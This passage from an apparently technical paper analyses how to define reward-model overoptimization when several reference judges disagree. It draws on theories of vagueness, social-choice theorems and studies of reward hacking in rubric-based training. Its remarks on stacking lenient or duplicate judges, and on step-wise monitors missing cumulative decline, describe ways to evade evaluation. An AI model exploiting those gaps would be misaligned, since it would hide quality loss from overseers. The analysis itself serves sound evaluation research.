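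To apply this to "this model has been overoptimized", we can have each admissible reference supply one precisification of "quality has fallen", with the baseline and threshold fixed. The sentence is then true of c3, where all three reference scores are below their c0 values, and neither true nor false of c1 and c2, where the references disagree. The all-references row of the running example has "no" for both c1 and c2, but a supervaluationist would distinguish them from a checkpoint where no reference shows decline, for which the sentence is false.

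Some claims about the split checkpoints are still true. "If c1 is overoptimized, so is c2" holds on every reference, because only R1 shows decline at c1, and it also shows decline at c2. "Some checkpoint was the first to be overoptimized" also holds on every reference, although the first one is c1 on R1, c2 on R2 and c3 on R3. Supervaluationists treat heaps of sand the same way. They accept that some number of grains is the smallest that makes a heap, but deny that any particular number is definitely the smallest.

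A supervaluationist would therefore object to the statement that overoptimization began at c3, because it is false on R1 and R2. Only *definite* overoptimization begins there. This matters to a developer looking for the cause of a failure, because the harmful change may have come well before the first decline shared by all references.

### Whether references are like precisifications

Fine treats admissibility as an undefined primitive. Roberts gives it some content in *Supervaluationism Without Gaps*. Roughly, an admissible sharpening of a word includes every clear case, excludes every clear non-case, and does not include one thing while leaving out another that clearly fits the word better. The requirements about clear cases correspond to the condition that a reference must be competent where the answers are undisputed. The requirement about comparisons adds that if everyone agrees one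 checkpoint's responses are worse than another's, a reference that shows decline at the better checkpoint and none at the worse one should not be admissible.

The analogy works less well when references disagree because one of them is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Vagueness* distinguishes relative borderline cases, which a better method of inquiry could settle, from absolute ones, which no method could. A split caused by an evaluator's error is a relative borderline case. Whether quality fell is then a matter of fact, and a decline by every reference is strong evidence that it did. When the references split, the claim that quality fell can be described as "neither true nor false" only if they apply different standards.

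Odrowąż-Sypniewska and the encyclopedia both report Michael Tye's doubt about the theory itself. "John went to the bank" may be true whichever kind of bank the speaker meant, but Tye denies that this makes the sentence true before anyone has settled the meaning. His doubt matters less for testing models than for a theory of truth. A developer wants to know whether the model will count as worse whichever of the standards people eventually adopt, and can learn this from a unanimous decline even if "overoptimized" has no settled meaning yet.

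Requiring unanimity also has a logical drawback. Roberts shows that a supervaluationist who equates truth with supertruth must give up some instances of proof by cases. "Mark is bald" implies that Mark is definitely bald, and "Mark is not bald" implies that he is definitely not bald. Mark is either bald or not bald, but it doesn't follow that he is definitely one or the other, because he may be a borderline case. A developer could make the same mistake about c1 by reasoning that the model is either overoptimized or not, that the test will report failure if it is and success if it isn't, and that the test must therefore report one or the other. The references are split on c1, so a test that requires unanimity reports neither.

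Roberts argues that supervaluationists should keep the claim that supertruth is sufficient for truth and drop the claim that it is necessary. For models, the counterpart of the first claim is that unanimous decline is sufficient for failure. This is hard to dispute, since the any-reference and majority definitions also count unanimous decline as failure. The all-references definition adds that unanimous decline is necessary for failure, and this addition needs defending.

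### One approval as proof of success

Dominic Hyde reversed Fine's rule in 1997 with *subvaluationism*. As Odrowąż-Sypniewska explains, Hyde counts a sentence as true if it is true on at least one admissible precisification and false if it is false on at least one, so a borderline sentence is both true and false. Checkpoint c1 would be both overoptimized, because of R1, and not overoptimized, because of R2 and R3.

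To limit such contradictions, subvaluationists restrict how people may combine truths. Even if A is true and B is true, "A and B" may not be, because no single precisification makes both true. In the running example, "c2 is the best checkpoint" is true on R3 and "c2 is worse than c0" is true on R1, but no single reference makes both true. Someone who merges the results from every reference into one list may therefore describe the model in a way that no single reference supports.

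The any-reference definition follows Hyde's rule for failure, since a decline on one reference establishes it. If a developer counts everything short of failure as success, the two definitions swap roles for success. Under the all-references definition, one reference without a decline is enough to establish success, while the any-reference definition requires that no reference show a decline. The any-reference definition is therefore supervaluationist about success, and the all-references definition is subvaluationist about it.

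| | Enough for failure | Enough for success | A split case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-reference definition | one decline | no decline on any reference | failure |
| All-references definition | decline on every reference | one reference without decline | success |
| Supervaluationism | decline on every reference | no decline on any reference | neither |
| Subvaluationism | one decline | one reference without decline | both |

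Each definition makes one verdict hard to reach and the other easy, so the choice between them partly depends on who has to prove what. An auditor who accuses a developer of releasing a degraded model has good reason to want every reference to show a decline. A developer who advertises that training did no harm should likewise need every reference to show no decline, but the all-references definition requires only one.

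Supervaluationism requires every reference to support a verdict before it counts as true, while subvaluationism requires only one, yet both sort checkpoints into the same three groups. They differ over whether a verdict on which the references split is neither true nor false, or both. Fine suspected that this dispute might be "purely verbal", because a sentence that is true for someone who says "neither" is true and not false for someone who says "both". He still preferred "neither" as closer to the usual notions of assertion and verification. The encyclopedia cites experiments in which borderline cases prompted "both" as readily as "neither", so ordinary speech doesn't clearly support him. Both theories treat split cases as a separate category, but what a developer should do with a model in that category is a different question.

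### One change for each reference, or one for all

Before training, a developer may want to know whether a given proxy could produce a unanimous decline at all. Two claims about this sound alike:

- There are *separate changes*: for each reference, some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers that reference.
- There is a *shared change*: some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers every reference at once.

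Under the all-references definition, overoptimization occurs only when every reference declines over the same change. It is not enough for each reference to decline over some change, because those changes may differ. Similarly, every way of making "heap" precise sets a smallest number of grains that counts as a heap, but no number is the smallest under all of them.

The claim about separate changes is nearly always true. Skalse and colleagues proved that it can fail on a policy set containing an open set only if the proxy or one of the references is trivial, or the proxy orders all policies exactly as one of the references does. A developer who finds that a proxy is hackable against each of five references separately therefore learns very little about the proxy.

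A shared change is more informative, because some useful proxies rule it out. In the earlier table of three responses, the proxy was the mean of references U and V, and it was hackable against each of them. But no change can raise the mean of two scores while lowering both, so that proxy is completely safe against a unanimous decline.

### When a shared change is impossible

The mean is one case of a general condition. The derivation below applies a known theorem about linear inequalities to the setting of Skalse and colleagues, and is not a published result.

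A policy's average score is linear in its visit counts. Skalse and colleagues also prove that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, in a space whose dimension is the number of states times one less than the number of actions. From a policy inside that set, a small enough step can go in any direction v in the space. Write the proxy as a vector p and the k references as vectors r_1 to r_k, so that a step v changes the proxy's score by p · v and the score from reference i by r_i · v. A shared change is a step for which

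p · v > 0 and r_i · v < 0 for every i.

Gordan's theorem, from 1873, covers any finite list of vectors. Either some v has a positive product with all of them, or some nonnegative weights, not all zero, make their weighted sum zero, and never both. If we apply it to the list p, −r_1, …, −r_k, we find that no shared change exists exactly when there are nonnegative numbers λ_0, …, λ_k, not all zero, with

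λ_0 p = λ_1 r_1 + … + λ_k r_k.

Suppose λ_0 is positive. Dividing by it gives

J_P(π) = w_1 J_1(π) + … + w_k J_k(π) + c, with every w_i ≥ 0,

so the proxy is a nonnegative weighted sum of the references, up to a constant c. If λ_0 is zero, some nonnegative weighted sum of the references is the same for every policy, so the references can never all fall together, whatever the proxy does. Both equations hold for all policies in the set, however far apart, so a proxy that meets the condition is safe against large changes as well as small ones.

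For example, suppose only the accuracy and clarity of a model's responses can vary. One reference, R1 = (1, 0), scores accuracy alone, and another, R2 = (0, 1), scores clarity alone. The proxy (2, 1) equals 2 × R1 + R2, so it must fall if accuracy and clarity both fall. It is still hackable against R1 alone, since lowering accuracy by 1 and raising clarity by 3 raises the proxy by 1.

The proxy (1, −0.5) gives one point for each unit of accuracy and half a point for each unit of lost clarity. Writing it in terms of the references would require a weight of −0.5 on R2, which the condition forbids. The change (−1, −3) lowers accuracy by 1 and clarity by 3, and it raises the proxy by −1 + 1.5 = 0.5. Every change that raises this proxy while lowering accuracy also lowers clarity, by more than twice as much.

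A developer can also use the condition after the fact. At c3 in the running example, the proxy is above its starting value and all three references are below theirs. Leaving measurement noise aside, this comparison shows that no nonnegative weighting of R1, R2 and R3 describes the proxy, so the developer doesn't have to guess the weights.

A proxy will almost never meet the condition by accident, because the weighted sums of k references fill at most k dimensions of a space that, for a language model, has an enormous number. If the references can all fall together, a reward model trained without regard to them will almost certainly allow a shared decline somewhere. A model's parameters can't reach every policy, so the condition applies locally, to the directions of parameter change that raise each score fastest, and the weights may differ from one checkpoint to the next. This definition has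 an advantage over the any-reference definition because it allows safe proxies even when the references disagree, since anyone who can compute the references can write down a weighted sum of them.

A proxy that only approximates a nonnegative weighted sum of the references still gives some protection. If it stays within δ of such a sum plus a constant on every response, including heavily optimized ones, it can rise by at most 2δ while all the references fall. In the other direction, Nascimento (2025) proves in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* that if a group's utility function respects unanimous preferences up to some margin, it differs from a weighted sum of the members' utilities by at most half that margin.

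### The same result in social choice

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a close relative of the weighted-sum condition. He considered a society whose members each rank lotteries by expected utility, and an observer who ranks the same lotteries by expected utility on behalf of them all. If the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every member is, the observer's utility function must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant. In the present setting, the references correspond to the members, the proxy to the observer, and average scores to expected utilities.

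Harsanyi's condition does not restrict the signs of the weights, so the proxy (1, −0.5) satisfies it. De Meyer and Mongin (1995) published the version that matches the derivation above in *A note on affine aggregation*. They assume *Weak Pareto*, which requires the observer to prefer x to y whenever every member does, and *minimum agreement*, which requires that all members prefer the same option in at least one pair. They prove that the weights are then nonnegative and not all zero. Given minimum agreement and a proxy that is not constant, Weak Pareto is equivalent to the absence of a shared change. They mention that John Weymark had reached the same result through the Lemma of the Alternative, which is related to Gordan's theorem.

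De Meyer and Mongin also require the achievable combinations of scores to form a convex set. The set is convex if a developer can mix any two policies by tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. The derivation from Gordan's theorem needs only an open set of policies. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon relax the assumption that each person can rank all the options. They represent a person's preferences with a set of utility functions, and obtain a set of aggregation rules instead of a single one. Their model fits better when one "reference" is a list of criteria that allows several scorings.

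The LessWrong forum post *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to AI systems that would act for many people. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that an AI system should do what people would want if they knew more and thought longer.) The post argues that such a system should add up people's utilities on some common scale, because any alternative can lead it to choose something bad for everyone.

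Avoiding choices that are bad for everyone is a weak requirement, though, because the theorem permits any nonnegative weights, including zero. In the example of accuracy and clarity, a proxy identical to R1 meets it, with a weight of 1 on accuracy and 0 on clarity. Training on that proxy could destroy clarity without counting as a failure under the all-references definition, because accuracy would keep rising.

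### References that can never fall together

If λ_0 must be zero in the equation from Gordan's theorem, no proxy can count as a failure under the all-references definition. De Meyer and Mongin illustrate this with two members whose utilities are y and −y. Their preferences are opposite, so Weak Pareto never applies, and the observer may care about something else altogether.

With three or more references, the conflict can be harder to notice. Suppose responses contain only explanation, examples and caveats, and each of three references scores the share of the text given to one of them. Any two of these scores can fall together, but all three cannot, because the shares always add up to 1. A developer who checked the references in pairs would find no problem, yet no model would ever count as a failure.

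The conditions for admissibility rule out conflicts as complete as this one. A competent reference must score a correct sum above a wrong one, and the three evaluators that only measure shares of text would fail that check. If every reference passes it, a policy that replaces correct sums with wrong ones lowers every score, which is all that minimum agreement requires.

This helps only to a limited extent, because references that agree about arithmetic errors can still be exactly opposed on everything else. Among policies that make no undisputed mistakes, no change may then ever count as a failure under the definition. Its defenders can accept this, because if the standards conflict so thoroughly that no change is worse by all of them, people disagree about what the model should be like, and calling a change overoptimization would mean taking one side. Calling it a success would also mean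 taking a side, so this defence works for supervaluationism, which gives no verdict on split cases, but not for a developer who counts them all as passes.

### A reference with the proxy's flaw

Under the any-reference definition, a single eccentric evaluator whose score falls can make every model count as overoptimized. The all-references definition has the opposite problem, because a single evaluator whose score rises with the proxy can keep every model from counting as overoptimized. For example, if one reference is a copy of the proxy, the proxy is a weighted sum of the references with a weight of 1 on the copy and 0 on the rest. The references then cannot all decline while the proxy rises, however far the other scores fall.

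A new reference can turn a failure into a split case even if it isn't a copy of the proxy. Suppose the example of accuracy and clarity has a third reference, R3 = (1, −1), which someone built separately but which also rewards obscure writing. The flawed proxy (1, −0.5) is exactly halfway between R1 and R3, so it now meets the weighted-sum condition. The change (−1, −3) still lowers accuracy and clarity, but it raises R3 by 2, so it becomes a split case.

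De Meyer and Mongin give a more extreme case, in which the observer's utility is x and the two members' utilities are −x and 0. The observer's preferences are the exact opposite of the first member's, but Weak Pareto still holds because the second member never prefers one option to another. An evaluator that gives every response full marks has the same effect on the all-references definition, as does a judge whose scores have reached the top of the scale by the time training begins.

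The admission check, which uses late-checkpoint responses with undisputed faults, catches the evaluator that always gives full marks. It also catches R3 if everyone involved accepts that obscure writing is a fault, but it won't catch a flaw that nobody thought to include. An exploitation rate that counts only responses every judge rejects has the same weakness, so it is best read as a lower bound.

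### Agreement for different reasons

Even a unanimous decline may be weak evidence that a policy got worse. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) discusses what economists call *spurious unanimity*, in which people agree only because their differences in beliefs and tastes cancel out. Suppose a policy starts recommending a medicine more often. One evaluator believes the medicine makes patients drowsy and counts drowsiness as a harm. Another believes it keeps them awake and counts wakefulness as a harm. Both lower their scores, but if they agreed on what the medicine does, one of them would approve.

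Averages can produce a similar effect without any false beliefs. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half are about programming. R1 falls by 2 points on the medical prompts and rises by 1 on the programming prompts, while R2 rises by 1 on the medical prompts and falls by 2 on the programming prompts. Both averages fall by half a point. The order of "each" and "some" matters again here, because each reference falls on some kind of prompt, but there is no kind on which both fall.

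The medical case is the more serious of the two, because the evaluators would no longer all agree once somebody looked up the facts. Checking evaluators' competence on factual questions reduces that risk. In the case with two kinds of prompts, the overall decline is real by both standards, but a developer looking for responses that every evaluator dislikes will not find any.

### More references, fewer verdicts

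Adding a reference to the admissible set can turn a failure into a split case, but never the reverse. In the running example, with R3 alone, c1 and c2 are successes and c3 is a failure. Adding R2 makes c2 a split case, and then adding R1 makes c1 one too, so only c3 still has a definite verdict. A developer who wants to avoid being judged a failure therefore has a reason to admit as many references as possible, which is the opposite of the incentive under the any-reference definition.

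The verdicts that remain are more durable. Fine requires any theory of vagueness to satisfy *stability*, meaning that a definitely true sentence stays true when people make the language more precise. Dropping references from the set makes "overoptimized" more precise. If people later agree to prefer any one of the three references, c3 will still be a failure. The majority verdict against c2 would not survive a choice of R3, because c2 is the best checkpoint on R3.

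Stability protects a verdict only against changes within the set, and people may disagree about the set itself. Odrowąż-Sypniewska raises the corresponding problem for supervaluationism. If "admissible" is itself vague, it is unclear which sentences are true on every admissible precisification. Suppose nobody can say whether R3 is competent enough to belong to the set. Then c2 is definitely overoptimized if R3 is excluded and a split case if it is included. Requiring the verdict to hold on both versions of the set gives the same result as including R3, so every unresolved doubt about a reference's competence makes failure harder to establish.

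## Failure as decline by a majority or by a combined score

If failure requires a decline on every reference, one lenient evaluator can prevent a finding of failure, so many people who grade models with several judges use a weaker requirement. They often call the result a "consensus", a word that can mean any of three rules. *Unanimity* requires a decline on every reference, and a *majority of verdicts* requires a decline on more than half of them. A *combined reference* merges the scores into a single number and requires that number to fall.

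A single study can use all three. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions. A language model acted as the training judge and checked each response against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for that question. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria but played no part in training. The researchers chose training judges by comparing candidates with the majority vote of these three models. They calculated the reference score by taking the three models' unanimous judgement on each criterion and adding up the weights. They measured exploitation by counting criteria that the training judge had newly credited and all three models rejected.

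In the notation used so far, with k references in the admissible set, the majority definition counts policy π as overoptimized if J_P(π) > J_P(π0) and

J_i(π) < J_i(π0) − t for more than k/2 of the references.

A combined reference gives each reference a weight w_i ≥ 0, with the weights adding up to 1, and treats

M(π) = w_1 J_1(π) + … + w_k J_k(π)

as the only reference. With equal weights, M is the mean.

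### Counting falls and averaging them

A majority vote and a mean can disagree because the vote depends only on how many references decline, while the mean depends on the total change. At c1 in the running example, R1 falls by 3 points while R2 and R3 rise by 1 each. This is not a failure under the majority definition, since only one reference declines, but the mean falls from 3 to 2.67. If two references instead fall by 0.1 each and the third rises by 3, there is a failure under the majority definition even though the mean rises by almost a point.

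Unlike a majority verdict, the mean takes the size of each change into account, but it needs a common unit. R1's fall outweighs the two rises only if a point from R1 is worth about as much as a point from R2 or R3. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026), a study of how benchmarks combine several metrics, makes this objection to averaging criteria that only rank models. Suppose R3 used the scores 5, 10, 15 and 20 instead of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its ranking of the checkpoints and every majority verdict would stay the same. But the mean would rise from 5.67 at c0 to 6.67 at c1 and 7.67 at c2, then drop to 3.33 at c3, so c1 and c2 would count as successes instead of failures.

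A developer can divide each reference's scores by their standard deviation over a fixed set of responses. This gives every reference the same spread, but it magnifies tiny differences when a reference gives almost every response the same score. Anyone who averages the scores therefore has to argue that their units match, which is hard when the references apply different standards.

Using ranks avoids the need for a common unit but makes each verdict depend on which other checkpoints exist. Averaging ranks is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule. Suppose the numbers in the running example are ranks, with higher numbers better. When only c0 and c1 exist, R2 and R3 both rank c1 first, so c1 has the better average rank. Adding c2 makes all three checkpoints tie, and then adding c3 moves c0 ahead of c1. The verdict on c1 has changed from success to failure even though nobody has regraded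 its responses.

Gordienko and colleagues found this instability in published results for MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ranked 15 models on world history by accuracy, speed and length of output, and Claude-3-Opus placed ahead of GPT-3.5. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, Claude-3-Opus fell behind GPT-3.5. They found such reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

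### What a majority is worth

One argument for majority rule is that it is fair. Kenneth May proved that, for a choice between two options, it is the only decisive rule that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and never responds to a change of vote in the wrong direction. Comparing a checkpoint with its baseline is such a choice, so the theorem applies to references with different standards. But a developer may not want to treat the two options alike, because missing a harmful decline can be far worse than raising a false alarm.

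Another argument for using a majority is accuracy, which applies when the references are meant to measure the same thing but are sometimes wrong. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that a majority of independent voters who are each right more often than not becomes more reliable as voters are added. If three independent references are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right about 90% of the time.

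Language models used as judges fall far short of this. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the nine models labelled 1,000 pairs of sentences, each of which 100 people had also labelled. The models' majority matched the people's most common label 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. The best single judge reached 71.8%. On two other datasets the best judge beat the majority, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. The study estimates the number of effective votes as

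n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With the measured φ of 0.391, n_eff cannot exceed about 2.6 however many similar judges a developer adds.

Even full agreement improved accuracy less than one might expect. When all nine models gave the same label, they were right 90.9% of the time. Mahmoud and colleagues used macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally, to compare their three judges with medical experts. The unanimous verdict scored 80.5, and the individual judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9.

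Correlation also makes a majority easy to manipulate. A developer who adds two near-copies of one lenient reference to a set of three controls three of the five votes. Unlike the other two definitions, the majority definition gives no general reason to prefer a small or large set, because extra references can change a verdict in either direction. In the running example, c1 fails with R1 alone but passes once R2 and R3 are added, while c2 passes with R3 alone but fails once R1 and R2 are added. The developer therefore has an incentive to include references that are likely to agree with one another and with the desired verdict.

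### Three approved steps to a worse model

The step-by-step changes in the running example show a further problem.

| | c0 to c1 | c1 to c2 | c2 to c3 | c0 to c3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | −3 | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| R2 | +1 | −3 | +1 | −1 |
| R3 | +1 | +1 | −3 | −1 |
| References that rise | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | none |
| Change in the mean | −0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 | −1 |

At each step, two of the three references score the new checkpoint above the previous one, yet all three score c3 below c0. A monitor never reports a failure here if it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one and requires a majority of references to decline. A developer who replaces the current model whenever most evaluators prefer the new version is running such a monitor, perhaps without realizing it.

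Majority preferences can form a cycle, as Condorcet described in 1785. Here, a majority of references ranks c1 above c0, c2 above c1 and c3 above c2, but a majority also ranks c0 above c3. This happens even though each reference's ranking is consistent, because a different pair of references makes up the majority at each step.

Gordienko and colleagues found a cycle among real language models on formal logic questions. GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. These metrics measure quite different things, so they may conflict more than judges of overall quality would. Such cycles appeared in 51 of the 57 subjects, but this is weak evidence that they are common, because a subject needs only one cycle to be counted and 23 models form 1,771 possible trios. If three metrics ranked the models at random, about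 one trio in eighteen would form a cycle, or about 98 per subject.

The mean cannot cycle, because it ranks checkpoints by a single number. It falls from 3 to 2.67, 2.33 and 2. A monitor that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one would still miss this decline if its threshold were half a point, because the mean falls by a third of a point at each step, even though the total fall is a whole point. Using c0 as a fixed baseline solves both problems. c2 then counts as a failure under the majority definition, and its mean is also more than half a point below that of c0.

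A fixed baseline does not determine which checkpoint the developer should keep. In the running example, for each of the four checkpoints, a majority prefers another one, so there is no collective peak from which to measure a decline. The majority definition can still use a peak baseline if each reference is measured from its own peak.

Cycles should be uncommon along a single training run if the reference curves are smooth. Majority preferences cannot cycle when the options lie along a line and each voter's ratings rise to a single peak and then fall. Checkpoints can be lined up in training order, and the gold curves in Gao et al. have a single peak. With an odd number of such references, most of them rise at every step up to the median peak and fall at every step after it, so even a step-by-step monitor works. R1 and R2 do not meet the single-peak condition because they fall and later recover.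 Measurement error can produce similar dips and recoveries, especially between neighbouring checkpoints that are about equally good.

Asking judges to compare checkpoints directly creates another source of cycles. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), a study of language models that set priorities through pairwise comparisons, reviews evidence that a single model's choices often form cycles. Cycles are more common with weaker judges and, according to one finding the paper cites, when the items are close in quality. Scoring each checkpoint separately prevents cycles in a single judge's preferences, but majority votes across judges can still produce them.

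### How far majority-approved steps can lead

When options vary in several ways, cycles can be much larger. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that a chain of majority-approved steps generally connects almost any two options. This requires only that voters' preferences be continuous and that no two voters' preferences coincide locally. Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore reach nearly any outcome, even one that every voter likes less than the starting point. The path from c0 to c3 is a small example.

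The proxy's role in training is similar to that of the person who sets the agenda, because a step counts only if the proxy rises. A short derivation (not a published result) suggests that this requirement doesn't rule out most harmful paths. Suppose we write the proxy and the references as vectors, as in the analysis of unanimous decline, and none is a weighted sum of the others. From any policy inside an open set, we can then get any combination of small changes in their scores by choosing the right small step. One such step raises the proxy while changing the references in the proportions shown in the table, so a scaled-down version of the running example can start from any of these policies.

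Training need not follow such a path just because one exists. Feld, Grofman and Miller found in *Limits on Agenda Control* that even a single agent who controls the agenda faces significant limits. Moving the outcome towards the centre of the voters' preferences is much easier than moving it away, so plausible agendas probably end somewhere central. These limits depend on how the voters' preferences are arranged, and would have to be worked out separately for each set of references. Until someone has done that, a developer has little reason to rely on these limits when a fixed baseline is available.

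### Voting on criteria or on conclusions

Majority verdicts on a single response can also contradict each other. Suppose a response is good only if it is both accurate and concise, and three references judge it as follows.

| | Accurate? | Concise? | Good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | yes | yes |
| R2 | yes | no | no |
| R3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each reference is consistent, but the majority accepts both criteria and rejects the response that meets them. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the *discursive dilemma*. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. For example, a defendant may be liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. A majority of judges may accept each point, and a majority may still find the defendant not liable.

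With a third criterion, even a unanimous verdict can conflict with the majority votes on each criterion. Suppose a good response must also be safe, and each of the three references faults the response on only one criterion, a different one for each reference. The response then passes each criterion by two votes to one, but all three references reject it.

List and Pettit prove that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They consider rules that treat all judges alike, apply the same standard of support to every proposition, and work for any combination of individually consistent judgements. No such rule always produces a set of collective judgements that is complete and consistent and includes everything that follows from it.

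We can have the references vote on each criterion and derive the overall verdict from the results, which makes the response in the table good, or have them vote only on the overall verdict, which makes it bad. List and Pettit point out that no propositions are naturally the premises, since one person's conclusion may be another's premise. For overoptimization, there is a reason to vote on the overall verdict, because the definition depends on whether quality fell by each reference's own standard. If the vote were on criteria, a developer could truthfully report that most references saw no loss of accuracy and most saw no loss of concision, even though most saw an overall decline. Votes on criteria are still useful for finding out what went wrong.

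The dilemma disappears if the references can be ordered so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of references is odd, the majority then agrees with the middle reference on everything. References that differ only in strictness can be ordered this way, but those in the table cannot. Only R1 rates the response as good, so it must be at one end. Whichever reference is in the middle then disagrees with both of the others about either accuracy or concision.

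A large enough supermajority also restores consistency. List and Pettit report that, for m propositions, it must exceed (m − 1)/m of the judges. Fewer than 1/m of the judges then reject any one accepted proposition, so at least one judge accepts them all, and the accepted propositions are consistent because that judge's views are. Two criteria and an overall verdict make m = 3, so more than two-thirds must agree, which for three references means all of them. A rubric with ten criteria and an overall verdict needs more than ten-elevenths. At that level the panel would often reach no verdict, as it does under unanimity.

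### Single items and whole models

When a developer combines results from many prompts, it also matters whether they aggregate across prompts or across references first. Suppose the first three columns of the table of steps instead represent three prompts, and each entry is the change in a reference's score from the baseline to a later checkpoint. Every reference falls by a third of a point on average, so the later checkpoint is a failure even under the all-references definition. Yet two of the three references prefer the later response on every prompt, so no single prompt counts as a failure under that definition.

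The mean avoids this conflict because it falls by a third of a point whether one averages over references or prompts first. The results of majority and unanimity rules depend on the order, so a study that uses either has to specify whether it applies the rule to criteria, responses or whole models.

Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate takes the criteria that the training judge has newly credited since the previous checkpoint and measures the weighted share that all three outside judges reject. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger training judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. The high rates are good evidence that the policy exploited the weak judge, but a rate of zero would not have been good evidence that every judge's average had not fallen, because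 judges can reject different criteria.

Yang and colleagues report a measure at each level: the gold judge's average score and the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share of criteria that the training judge credits and the gold judge rejects. They use one gold judge, so they need no voting rule. With three, they would have to decide whether one, two or three rejections count as an overclaim.

A rule applied to criteria can also produce a decline that no reference shows. Take an invented rubric with four criteria of equal weight.

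| | Baseline | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria R1 credits | 1 | 2, 3 |
| Criteria R2 credits | 1 | 3, 4 |
| Criteria R3 credits | 1 | 2, 4 |
| Score from each reference | 25% | 50% |
| Score if a majority must credit a criterion | 25% | 75% |
| Score if all must credit a criterion | 25% | 0% |

Every reference doubles its score, but the unanimous score drops to zero because no criterion is met according to all three. A developer who used the unanimous score as a combined reference would therefore report a failure, although even the any-reference definition would not count this case as one. Such a reversal requires a lot of disagreement. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, each outside judge agreed with the majority of the other two on 95–97% of criteria, so a large reversal is unlikely there. However, they measured this agreement on responses from the model before training,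 and the judges may disagree more about heavily optimized responses.

### Which proxies are safe against a majority

The geometry of unanimous decline also shows which proxies can never produce a majority decline. The following is a derivation and not a published result. With three references, a majority declines only if at least two fall together. The proxy is therefore safe only if the weighted-sum condition holds for every pair, so that for each pair i and j

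p = a r_i + b r_j, with a, b ≥ 0.

The weights a and b may differ from pair to pair. Two directly opposed references can never both fall at once, so such a pair imposes no condition.

If the three references are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, no useful proxy meets all these conditions. Linear independence leaves only one way to write a proxy as a weighted sum of the three. The condition for R1 and R2 gives R3 a weight of zero, and the other two conditions do the same for R2 and R1, so every weight is zero and the proxy is constant.

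Suppose the references score accuracy, clarity and brevity, and the proxy is the mean of the three scores. If a change raises accuracy by 3 points and lowers clarity and brevity by 1 point each, the proxy rises by a third of a point even though two of the three references decline. A change that raises the mean can therefore lower a majority of the scores, but it cannot lower all of them.

A safe proxy exists when one reference lies between the other two. Suppose only accuracy and clarity vary, and the references weight them as R1 = (1, 0), R2 = (0, 1) and R3 = (1, 1). R3 is a safe proxy because it falls whenever any two references fall. Every pair includes R3 except R1 and R2, and if both of those fall, so does their sum, R3. The only other safe proxies are rescaled copies of R3. For example, the proxy (2, 1) cannot rise while R1 and R2 both fall, but the change (1, −1.5) raises it by 0.5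 while lowering R2 by 1.5 and R3 by 0.5.

The safe proxy is thus the middle reference, just as the middle judge decides every vote when List and Pettit's judges are ordered along a line. When three evaluators are built separately, one will almost never lie exactly between the other two, so in practice a developer who uses the majority definition has no proxy that is guaranteed to be safe. The any-reference definition has the same drawback.

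### Requiring a decline on r of k references

Under all three counting rules, a policy is overoptimized if at least r of the k references show decline. The any-reference definition sets r = 1, the all-references definition sets r = k, and a majority rule with three references sets r = 2. Other values of r can suit the purpose better, as in the 4-of-14 rule that Jain and colleagues found.

Choosing r this way requires examples with agreed answers. When the references apply different standards, choosing r is a judgement about which mistake is worse, so r should be lower for dangerous advice than for style. A fixed r also becomes a smaller share of the panel as the panel grows, so an r of 3 requires unanimity on a panel of three but only a minority on a panel of nine.

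Lowering r even slightly below k removes the guarantee that a proxy is safe. The argument for three references extends to any number. If k references are linearly independent and r is smaller than k, each reference is missing from some group of r. A safe proxy must be a weighted sum of the references in that group, so the missing reference gets a weight of zero. Every reference therefore gets a weight of zero, and only a constant proxy is safe. With ten such references, non-constant safe proxies exist if failure requires all ten to decline, but not if it requires only nine. When only nine must decline, every non-constant proxy allows some harmful change, though a particular training run may never make one.

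Any cut-off also discards information, because a policy that just misses it gets the same verdict as one that isn't overoptimized according to any reference. Some theories of vagueness avoid cut-offs by giving a sentence a degree of truth equal to the total weight of the precisifications that make it true. With equal weights, "this model is overoptimized" has degree 1/3 at c1, 2/3 at c2 and 1 at c3. Calling the sentence true once its degree reaches r/k gives the r-of-k rule.

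The verdicts do not contradict each other if they are left as degrees. In the table for the discursive dilemma, "accurate" and "concise" each have degree 2/3, and "accurate and concise" has degree 1/3. The contradiction appears only if every degree above one half counts as a yes. As with Fine's blob, the degrees of the parts do not determine the degree of the whole sentence.

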